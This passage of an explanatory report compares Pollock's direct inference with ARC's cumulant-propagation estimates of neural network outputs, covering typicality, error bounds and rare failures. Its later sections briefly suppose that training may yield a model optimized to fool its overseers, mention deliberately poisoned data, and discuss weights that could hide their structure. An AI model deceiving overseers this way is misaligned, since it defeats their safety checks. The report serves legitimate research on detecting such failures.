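Suppose that half of the subclasses of some class have an accident rate of 0 and the other half have a rate of 0.6. Someone who estimates 0.3 for every subclass is right on average, because 0.3 is the mean of the rates, but is off by 0.3 for each subclass. If the rates were all between 0.29 and 0.31, with the same mean, the estimate would be right on average and within 0.01 of the rate for each subclass.

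An estimate is correct on average if it equals a collection's mean. It is accurate in nearly every case if only a small share of the members differ from it by more than some tolerance. Pollock's principle of agreement is about accuracy in nearly every case. For the subsets of a finite set, the overall rate r is correct on average at every subset size, but it is accurate in nearly every case only when the subsets are large.

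Twin primes are a real example. Christiano and colleagues point out that the presumption of independence gives a number between 10,000 and 10,100 about a 1/100 chance of starting a twin prime pair, so we should expect about one pair in that range. They add that finding none, or several, would not be very surprising. By the same reasoning, the number of pairs behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. Exactly one head comes up in about 37% of such series, none in about 37%, and two or more in about 26%. An estimate of one pair would therefore be wrong for most intervals like this, even if it were correct on average. This interval has four pairs, which start at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091.

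Larger counts are easier to predict, because the typical error grows only as the square root of the count. With the corrections for divisibility and a separate probability for each number, the same method predicts about 8,248 pairs up to a million, and the actual count is 8,169.

### From a small average error to few exceptions

The mean squared error combines the two kinds of accuracy. It is the squared difference between the estimate and the members' mean, plus the members' variance. In the collection with rates of 0 and 0.6, the estimate equals the mean, so the whole error of 0.09 comes from the variance.

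A small mean squared error limits the number of exceptions, just as a small variance did for subsets. If the mean squared error is 0.0001, at most 0.0001/0.05², or 4%, of the cases can be off by more than 0.05. This is a form of Chebyshev's inequality. We cannot tighten this bound without further information, because an estimate could be exactly right in just over 96% of cases and off by slightly more than 0.05 in the rest.

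Counting subsets gives a much stronger result. If 30% of a very large set is A, the shares of As in its 2,100-member subsets have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7/2,100 = 0.0001, so r has the same mean squared error as in the example above. But by Hoeffding's inequality, the share differs from 0.3 by more than 0.05 in at most about 0.006% of these subsets, and the actual proportion is less than one in a million. Doubling the subsets to 4,200 members halves Chebyshev's bound to 2% and reduces Hoeffding's to about 1.5 in a billion.

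Hoeffding's inequality, unlike Chebyshev's, uses the fact that the share of As in a subset is an average over many members, none of which can change it by much. A large deviation requires many members to deviate in the same direction, which happens in very few subsets. We can't tell from the mean squared error alone whether the errors arise this way.

### From few exceptions to the average

If the quantities are bounded, being close in nearly every case also implies being close on average. Suppose that every value lies between 0 and 1, and that all but a share ε of them are within δ of r. The exceptions differ from r by at most 1, so the average is within δ + ε of r. With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the average is within 0.011 of r. By the same reasoning, the mean squared error is at most δ² + ε, which is 0.0011 in this example.

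This applies to Pollock's infinite collections, where the exceptions have proportion 0 for every tolerance δ. If we define averages over such a collection from its proportions in the usual way, the average must be within every δ of r, so it is exactly r. An expectable value is therefore also an expected value in the ordinary sense. For example, the average rate on the earlier list of classes with rates of .07 + .01/n is exactly .07, although no class on it has that rate.

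Without a bound, a few exceptions can dominate the average. ARC worries about this kind of case, in which a "dangerous" event is very rare but has a very high loss (the number that training tries to reduce). Suppose the loss is 10 million on one input in a million and 0 on the rest. An estimate of 0 is right for all but one input in a million, even though the average loss is 10. A training set of 100,000 random inputs would have about a 90% chance of not including the event.

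### Averages over inputs and averages over networks

A random neural network can vary in its inputs and in its weights. Wu and colleagues keep the weights fixed and average the output over random inputs. Physicists call this a quenched average, and they call an average over random weights an annealed average. Most research on wide random networks is of the annealed kind, fixing the inputs and studying how the outputs are distributed over random weights.

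These averages can be very different. Consider a network with one hidden layer of n ReLU units and a single output, whose inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the list of weights leading into hidden unit j, and v<sub>j</sub> the weight from that unit to the output. The number entering unit j is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Its positive part averages ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖/√(2π). So the network's average output over inputs is exactly

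(v<sub>1</sub>‖w<sub>1</sub>‖ + … + v<sub>n</sub>‖w<sub>n</sub>‖)/√(2π).

A network's average output is 0 when averaged over random weights. Every network has an equally likely counterpart with the signs of all its output weights reversed, and the average outputs of the two have opposite signs. An estimator that does not use the weights must give both networks the same estimate, so it cannot be right about both unless their average outputs are 0.

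The best single guess for all such networks is 0. Suppose the weights have variance 2/n, as in Wu and colleagues' networks. In a wide network ‖w<sub>j</sub>‖² is then close to 2, so each term in the formula has a variance of about 2/(πn), and the n terms together have a variance of about 2/π, or 0.64. The square root of this is the typical distance from 0 of about 0.8 mentioned earlier. The width n cancels out, so the guess doesn't get more accurate as networks get wider. Only about 5% of wide networks have an average within 0.05 of 0.

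The output of one such network has a variance of about 1.36 over inputs. Sampling two inputs would give a mean squared error of about 0.68, so guessing 0 is about as accurate as running the network twice. The formula gives the exact answer for each network because it uses the actual weights. Wu and colleagues' algorithms are also exact for networks with one hidden layer.

For some networks, 0 is right in every case. The activation function tanh satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so negating the input to a tanh network negates its output, provided the network has no bias terms, which are constants added to the number entering each unit. The average output over Gaussian inputs is then 0 whatever the weights are. Wu and colleagues added bias terms to their tanh networks to make the problem nontrivial.

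#### What concentrates as networks get wider

Although a network's average output does not concentrate, several other quantities do. In networks with the weights described above:

- The variance of the number entering a first-layer unit is close to 2. At width 256 it typically differs from 2 by about 0.18.
- The covariance between the numbers entering two different units is close to 0. Its typical size in the first layer, 2/√n, is 0.125 at width 256.
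- Cumulants of higher order are also close to 0. For the third-order cumulant of any three units, the typical size is at most of order 1/n, and each further pair of orders reduces it by another factor of n.

These results about cumulants, which Wu and colleagues prove for polynomial activation functions, determine which quantities an estimator can neglect. Setting a cumulant to 0 adds little error if it is close to 0 in nearly all wide networks. The average outputs differ from network to network, so the estimator has to compute them from the weights.

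#### What the error guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error averaged over random networks of width n. For covariance propagation, where the maximum cumulant order K is 2, the mean squared error is at most c/n² for some constant c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the share of networks whose estimate is off by more than δ is at most c/(n²δ²). Doubling the width divides this bound by 4, or by 8 if K is 3. In Pollock's theorem, the share of exceptions falls exponentially as the sets grow.

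Large errors are probably much rarer than Chebyshev's inequality allows. With polynomial activation functions, the error is itself a polynomial in the Gaussian weights, and a standard inequality shows that very large values of such polynomials are rare. But that inequality weakens as the degree rises, and the degree rises quickly with depth. The experiments used only five networks per setting, too few to show how common large errors are. If the method failed badly on one network in a hundred, five networks would include no such failure about 95% of the time.

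Sampling has a different kind of guarantee. The ARC researcher Eric (2025) explains in *ARC progress update* that randomly drawn inputs are representative with high probability, so an estimate based on them is unlikely to be far off. The probability is over the choice of inputs, not the choice of network, so the guarantee covers unusual networks too. Someone who suspects an unlucky sample can draw another. Cumulant propagation has no random step, so running it again on the same network gives the same error. To find out whether a particular network is an exception, one would have to use another method or track more cumulants.

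### Beliefs, bets and rare failures

Whether an estimate only needs to be correct on average depends on how we want to use it. Pollock's statistical syllogism supports a belief about a particular case only if most cases like it have the property in question. If half of the subclasses have a rate of 0 and half have a rate of 0.6, the syllogism gives a reason to believe that the rate in a particular subclass is not close to 0.3, even though 0.3 is the average.

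Accuracy in nearly every case also allows us to detect hidden structure. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of its possible inputs, and we had expected 50%. If the 2<sup>100</sup> outputs were like separate coin tosses, the share of 1s would nearly always be within 10<sup>−14</sup> of a half, so chance could not explain a difference of one percentage point. Eric argues that some structure must explain it. Different gates might reuse the same inputs, so that their outputs are correlated, or only the first 10 bits might matter, as in the earlier example. In the second case there are only 1,024 separate outputs, and the share of 1s typically differs from a half by about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is unremarkable. An explanation of the circuit should include the fact that only 10 bits matter, but there may be no further reason why the share is 49%.

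Being correct on average is enough for many bets. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 subclasses of equal size, chosen independently from the collection with rates of 0 and 0.6. The overall rate will typically be within about 0.01 of 0.3, so premiums based on 0.3 will nearly cover the claims. This would not work if all the subclasses shared some unknown feature that gave them the same rate, because the overall rate would be either 0 or 0.6. An insurer with a single subclass and only enough capital for a rate of 0.5 would also have a 50% chance of going bankrupt.

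Training a network is like making many bets, since each step relies on a new estimate. Wu and colleagues note that their estimates of the loss have bias but no variance, while sampled estimates have variance but no bias. Errors from separate samples tend to cancel over many steps, but a bias may not. They suggest that this difference may favor ordinary training, which was slightly more efficient in their experiment.

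For rare failures, an estimate can be correct on average but misleading almost every time. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and we estimate it by running the network on 5,695 random inputs. In about 99.4% of attempts, the event doesn't occur, and we estimate the probability at 0. In the rest, the estimate is at least 1/5,695, which is about 176 times too high. Averaged over all attempts, the estimate is exactly right, but someone who estimates the probability only once to decide whether a system is safe will almost certainly get 0.

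Cumulant propagation did much better on such events, but Wu and colleagues again measured an average error. They tested 205 random networks, sorted them into seven groups by the true probability of the event, and divided the root mean squared error in each group by the root mean squared probability. If this relative error is 30%, Chebyshev's inequality still allows up to 9% of the networks in a group to have errors larger than the group's typical probability. The estimate could be near 0 for these networks even though the event is as likely as in the others. By the same inequality, limiting such errors to one network in a thousand would require a relative error of about 3%.

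### The two arguments compared

The following comparison is this report's own, not Pollock's or ARC's. It uses Wu and colleagues' algorithm as its example of a heuristic estimator because that algorithm has the most precise guarantee.

| | Nonclassical direct inference | Cumulant propagation |
|---|---|---|
| What it estimates | The rate of A in a class C | A network's average output |
| What varies | The choice of A, B and C | The inputs in the average, and the weights when measuring error |
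| What is held fixed | The known rates and the relations between the classes | The actual weights when estimating, and the distribution of weights when measuring error |
| Kind of guarantee | Nearly every choice is within δ of r, with exponentially few exceptions in large finite sets | The mean squared error over random networks is at most of order 1/n<sup>K</sup> |
| How new information enters | A new fact rules out some choices, and the rest may cluster around a different value | Further calculation, such as including higher cumulants, corrects the estimate |

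In Pollock's argument, how much a new fact can raise the share of exceptions depends on how many cases it rules out. If exceptions make up a share ε of a collection, and a share s of the collection fits the new fact, then exceptions make up at most ε/s of the cases that remain, even if every exception fits the fact.

For example, if Maryland has 100,000 drivers and their overall accident rate is 7%, fewer than one in a billion of the possible groups of these drivers have a rate more than half a percentage point from 7%. If we then learn that a group has a property shared by one group in a million, at most one in a thousand of the groups with that property have a rate outside this range. We can therefore still expect a rate of about 7% after learning most facts of this kind. A fact that is true of far fewer groups can change the expectation, as when we learn that a group consists entirely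 of car owners.

A low mean squared error is less robust to new information. If it is 0.0001 and a new fact fits 1% of the cases, the mean squared error among those cases could be as high as 0.01, a typical error of 0.1. If an estimate is only correct on average, there is no such limit on its error after a new fact is learned. Learning that a subclass belongs to the half with a rate of 0 makes 0.3 wrong even on average.

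We may lack facts about a driver, but cumulant propagation starts with all the weights and the input distribution, which together determine the answer. The answer is uncertain only because calculating it exactly would take too long, so new information comes from computing more, for example by raising K.

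## Are the cases we ask about like most cases?

We ask about classes we can describe, such as the drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha, rather than classes picked by tossing a coin for each driver. The classes we can describe are a tiny part of all classes, so the principle of agreement could be true even if most of the classes we ask about were exceptions to it.

### More exceptions than descriptions

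Suppose again that B has 1,000 members, 300 of which are A, and that a subset agrees with B if its share of As is within 0.05 of 0.3. Only about 1 subset in 2,000 disagrees. But B has 2<sup>1000</sup> subsets, so there are about 2<sup>989</sup> exceptions.

There are far fewer descriptions than exceptions. Suppose we write each description as a string of at most 500 zeros and ones, which is enough for about 60 characters of ordinary text. There are fewer than 2<sup>501</sup> such strings, and each picks out at most one subset. The exceptions outnumber the subsets we can describe by roughly 2<sup>488</sup> to 1, so counting alone doesn't rule out that every subset we can describe is an exception.

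A larger B does not help. If B has 100,000 members, fewer than one subset in 2<sup>800</sup> disagrees, but there are more than 2<sup>99,000</sup> exceptions, and the number of descriptions is still only 2<sup>501</sup>.

Arithmetic rules out the most extreme possibility. B itself has a short description and agrees with B exactly. Similarly, suppose we sort all the drivers by their girlfriend's first name, with one more group for those who have no girlfriend. Weighted by group size, the accident rates must average 7%, so groups with a rate of 14% or more can contain at most half of the drivers.

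How often real classes match the overall rate depends on how we divide things up. Prime numbers provide an example that anyone can check. Of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, 168 are prime, or 16.8%. Here are two ways of dividing them into ten classes of 100:

| Classes | Percentage of primes in each class | Classes within 5 points of 16.8% |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of a hundred (1–100, 101–200 and so on) | 25, 21, 16, 16, 17, 14, 16, 14, 15, 14 | 9 of 10 |
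| Last digit (0, 1, 2 and so on) | 0, 40, 1, 42, 0, 1, 0, 46, 0, 38 | 0 of 10 |

About 84% of all 100-member subsets are within 5 points of the overall share. A similar proportion of the blocks are, but none of the classes by last digit are, even though both kinds of class are equally easy to describe. A number's last digit determines whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, which affects whether it can be prime.

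### Pollock's replies

Pollock takes up the objection near the end of the 2007 manuscript. He says that if prob(A/B) is high, people who infer that Bs are A will generally be right. He thinks we cannot ask more of a default rule, since a rule that never led to a false conclusion would not be one. Some people ask why they should follow the rule for an inference they will make only once. Pollock answers that "all cases are single cases." For example, an insurer who sets a thousand premiums sets each of them once.

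This deals with the worry about single cases but not the one about selection. If an insurer mostly asks about exceptional classes, the rule will mislead him in most of the single cases he meets, even though it is right for nearly all the classes he could have asked about.

Pollock raises this worry himself. He writes that the cases that interest us "tend to be highly structured" and may, like the exceptions, make up a proportion 0 of all cases. He accepts that our cases could logically all be exceptions. But the probability that an arbitrary set of cases contains only exceptions is 0. He concludes that, unless we say more about how our cases are structured, the probability that they are all exceptions is also 0.

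To reach this conclusion, Pollock has to treat our set of cases as an arbitrary one. He is using the statistical syllogism again, this time on sets of cases instead of classes. The inference is reliable only if our set is like most sets, which the critic doubts.

The same reasoning fails for real numbers. Nearly all of them are irrational, so an arbitrary list has probability 0 of containing only rational ones. Yet the prices in a shop are all rational, because they have to be written with a few digits. If the classes we can describe also make up a proportion 0 of all classes, the axioms do not determine how many of them agree with the overall rate.

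Pollock could reply that we know why prices are rational, whereas the critic has given no reason to think that classes with short descriptions have unusual accident rates. This is a fair defense of the default, since the mere possibility that our cases are special does not override it. But the defense depends on our having no reason for suspicion, and the probability of 0 does not strengthen it.

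Pollock's remarks about a different rule suggest one such reason. He says the default of .5 for an unknown prob(F/G) will "almost invariably be defeated" in the cases that interest us, because we already suspect a connection. People often choose narrower classes for the same reason. An insurer is more likely to ask about drivers with convictions for drunk driving than about drivers whose girlfriend is named Martha, because he suspects that the convicted drivers have a different rate. Pollock does not apply his remark to nonclassical direct inference. If he did, he would have to say what we should expect when we suspect a difference but don't know its size.

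Pollock's remaining reply is that most failures of a default, unless it is one of the basic laws, can be predicted from another default. He infers that even among the exceptions to one default, most inferences that take account of the basic laws are correct.

We can see this with prime numbers. Once we know that 40% of the numbers ending in 1 are prime, we should expect about 40% among those above 500, and the actual share is 36%. One measurement corrects many later estimates. But the measurement helps only after someone has made it, and even if *most* of the remaining inferences are correct, we can again ask whether the ones we actually make are typical.

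### Fixing the classes and varying the target

A better argument keeps the subclasses of B fixed and varies A. We first list all the subclasses that anyone is likely to ask about, then consider every possible A, meaning every subset of B that contains a share r of B's members.

Suppose a class C on the list has k members. Across all the targets, the number of As in C has the same hypergeometric distribution as before, because we are still counting the ways a set of k things and a set of rn things can overlap. So, by Hoeffding's inequality, the proportion of As in C differs from r by more than δ for at most a fraction 2exp(−2kδ²) of the targets.

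If the list has M classes, each with at least k members, we can add up these bounds. The share of targets for which *any* class on the list disagrees is at most

M × 2exp(−2kδ²).

If M = 2<sup>40</sup> (about 1.1 trillion classes), k = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound for one class is about 4 × 10<sup>−22</sup>, and multiplying it by M gives about 4 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. So for all but about one target in two billion, every class is within 0.05 of the overall rate.

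This makes it much harder to believe that all the large classes we can describe are exceptions. It could happen for some targets, but they would be extremely rare. The classes also don't have to be much larger when the list is longer. To make the share of bad targets at most η, it is enough that

k = ln(2M/η)/(2δ²).

For all 2<sup>501</sup> descriptions of up to 500 bits, with η = 10<sup>−9</sup> and δ = 0.05, classes of about 74,000 members are large enough. The objection's original example uses a set with only 1,000 members, which has no classes of that size, so the argument does not answer the objection in that case.

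The result is weaker for smaller classes but still useful. Suppose there are 100 names, and for each name, 500 drivers have a girlfriend with that name. Averaged over all the possible targets, fewer than one of these 100 groups has an accident rate outside the range from 4% to 10%. If any group did fall outside that range, we would not know which.

#### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to the actual target only if the properties that define the classes did not influence that target. A randomized clinical trial meets this condition by design. Suppose a computer assigns half of the patients at random to receive a drug, and let A be the patients who receive it. For nearly every possible assignment, about half of the women, half of the smokers and half of any other large class on the list receive the drug. Nobody has to check each class, provided that the list does not depend on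 the assignment.

The argument would not work if A were the patients who recover, because age and smoking affect recovery. Similarly, alcohol and driving at night affect accidents, and divisibility determines which numbers are prime. Primes are one of the rare targets whose proportion differs between classes of numbers grouped by last digit.

A critic can also repeat the original objection about the target. There are about 2<sup>36,600</sup> ways to choose 7,000 of the 100,000 drivers, and "drivers who have an accident" is one of the few we can describe, so counting targets cannot show that this one is typical. We need the factual claim that whatever causes accidents has little to do with the names of drivers' girlfriends. This is a version of the earlier condition that selection into C must be unrelated to being A. An insurer can investigate this claim because he knows something about the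 causes of accidents. He may find it only approximately true, since some names are more common in certain regions and accident rates differ between regions.

We also have to make the list without looking at who is in A. An analyst who has the accident records can always find a class that disagrees, such as the drivers whose premiums rose after a claim.

### A similar dispute in physics

Suppose a partition confines a gas to the left half of a box. If someone removes it, the gas spreads through the whole box. Physicists who follow Ludwig Boltzmann, a founder of statistical mechanics, explain this by counting the possible states of the gas. With N molecules, only 1 in 2<sup>N</sup> arrangements has all of them on the left, and in nearly all the others the gas is spread almost evenly. They call these nearly even states "typical." On this view, we should expect the gas to spread because nearly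 every state it could have started in, given that it was confined to the left half, leads to an even distribution.

Critics object that a rare state is still possible, and that what a gas does depends on how its molecules move. If the molecules never collided and each moved straight up and down, the gas would stay on the left forever. Counting states does not explain why real gases don't behave this way. Defenders reply that such states have proportion 0 among the possible states, and that nothing about how we prepare a gas favors them.

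Their reply relies on a fact about how the gas was prepared, and the count gives the wrong answer without it. Nearly all the states in which a gas fills a box came from earlier states in which it also filled the box. If we knew only the present distribution and relied on the count, we would conclude that the gas was already spread out an hour ago. But it was behind the partition then, so its present state is one of the rare ones. We can use the count to predict the future because nobody arranged the molecules' starting motions according to where they would end up.

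### Networks shaped by training

The weights of a trained neural network are not like most possible weights. A network starts with random weights, and ARC's results about average outputs are for weights of that kind. Training changes the weights to improve the network's performance.

Even a simple search can find exceptions. Suppose a network has 2<sup>40</sup> possible settings, each computing an unrelated random function that outputs 0 or 1 on each of 10,000 inputs. The average output is about 0.005 away from 1/2 for a typical setting, but about 0.036 away for the most extreme one, so a search for the most extreme setting makes the error of estimating 1/2 about seven times larger. That estimate would still be within 0.05, as in the argument about fixed classes.

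Eric considers a search of this kind, in which training tries many random candidates until it finds an unlucky one. A program that monitors the search can detect that the result is unlucky but cannot give a short proof of this, so the estimator has to rely on the program's report. Eric also describes a version in which the estimator does not rely on unverifiable reports and gets more time to make up for the selection. He likes this version less, in part because he doubts that the extra time would be practical.

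Training can also build structure into the weights. In 2025, ARC studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer of weights is random and training sets the second. Eric reports that ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work here, because for the worst choices of second-layer weights the largest cumulants can be high-order ones. ARC instead treated the number entering the output unit as a polynomial in the inputs, with coefficients taken from the explanation. The cumulants are then infinite sums. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, brute force can approximate these sums in the time available. For more modest widths, ARC was still looking for an efficient method.

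#### A different collection to be typical of

As a remedy, ARC proposes finding another collection in which the trained network is typical. ARC compares its work to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and each step of training as the much harder inductive step. One idea is for the explanation to describe a more structured distribution of weights, from which the model's actual weights look like a random draw. Similarly, when we learn that a group of drivers all own their cars, we use the owners' rate instead of the general one.

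*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an essay by an ARC researcher, connects this idea to two measures of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Its sophistication is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that specifies a collection in which the object looks random. A long series of coin tosses has high Kolmogorov complexity but low sophistication, because "a random series of this length" describes everything important about it.

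The essay notes that any strange property lowers an object's Kolmogorov complexity. For example, someone who knows A can list in order the 2<sup>989</sup> exceptions among the subsets of a 1,000-member set. Identifying any exception by its position in the list then takes about 989 bits, instead of the 1,000 a typical subset needs. The converse is false, since a subset with a short description may well agree with the overall rate. The 11 bits saved reflect only that the subset is an exception and don't explain why it is one.

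ARC wants descriptions that give reasons and that a computer can use quickly. For AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce the network. But using this description would mean repeating the training. In its essay, ARC suggests supplementing the description with a series of longer programs that take less and less time to run.

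Eric outlines a related plan in which ARC would first look for an estimator that works on every program without a compression, meaning a much shorter program that can quickly do the same job. If a program does have a compression, the estimator would then work on that instead. He says it is unclear whether a process running alongside training could find the compression in time. ARC has since said that the approach probably does not work quite as stated. A model might begin by computing a one-way function of its weights, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The estimator might then need a compression of the function's output, not of the weights.

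ARC wants to watch training because the structure of the finished weights may be hidden. According to ARC's essay, most cryptographers believe that any program can be rewritten so that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its behavior. If the same could be true of weights, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case.

The essay is less strict about the data a model meets in use. Nobody can deduce from the weights how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC accepts that it must learn such things from samples. The author treats the model differently because training has optimized it to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, whereas nature's parameters have not been optimized this way. He makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data. The argument about fixed classes rests on a similar assumption, since it also depends on how the thing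 we are studying came about.

#### Doubts about the remedy

Some evidence suggests that using a model's internals helps with rare outputs. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that methods of this kind beat naive sampling, but that the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler models, such as networks with random weights. For trained networks, ARC's essay admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying structure and using it in an estimate. It adds that "continued failure will be a huge red flag."

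Critics doubt that ARC can separate a model's structure from facts about the world. A language model trained on human writing may succeed because of regularities in that writing, and nobody could deduce those regularities from its weights. ARC's answer is to learn about the data from samples, but according to the essay, ARC has spent very little time working on the problem concretely.

In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director says it is very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. But ARC also needs these explanations to be not much harder to find than the phenomena themselves, and he thinks the chance of that is less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach won't work, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within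 6 to 12 months.
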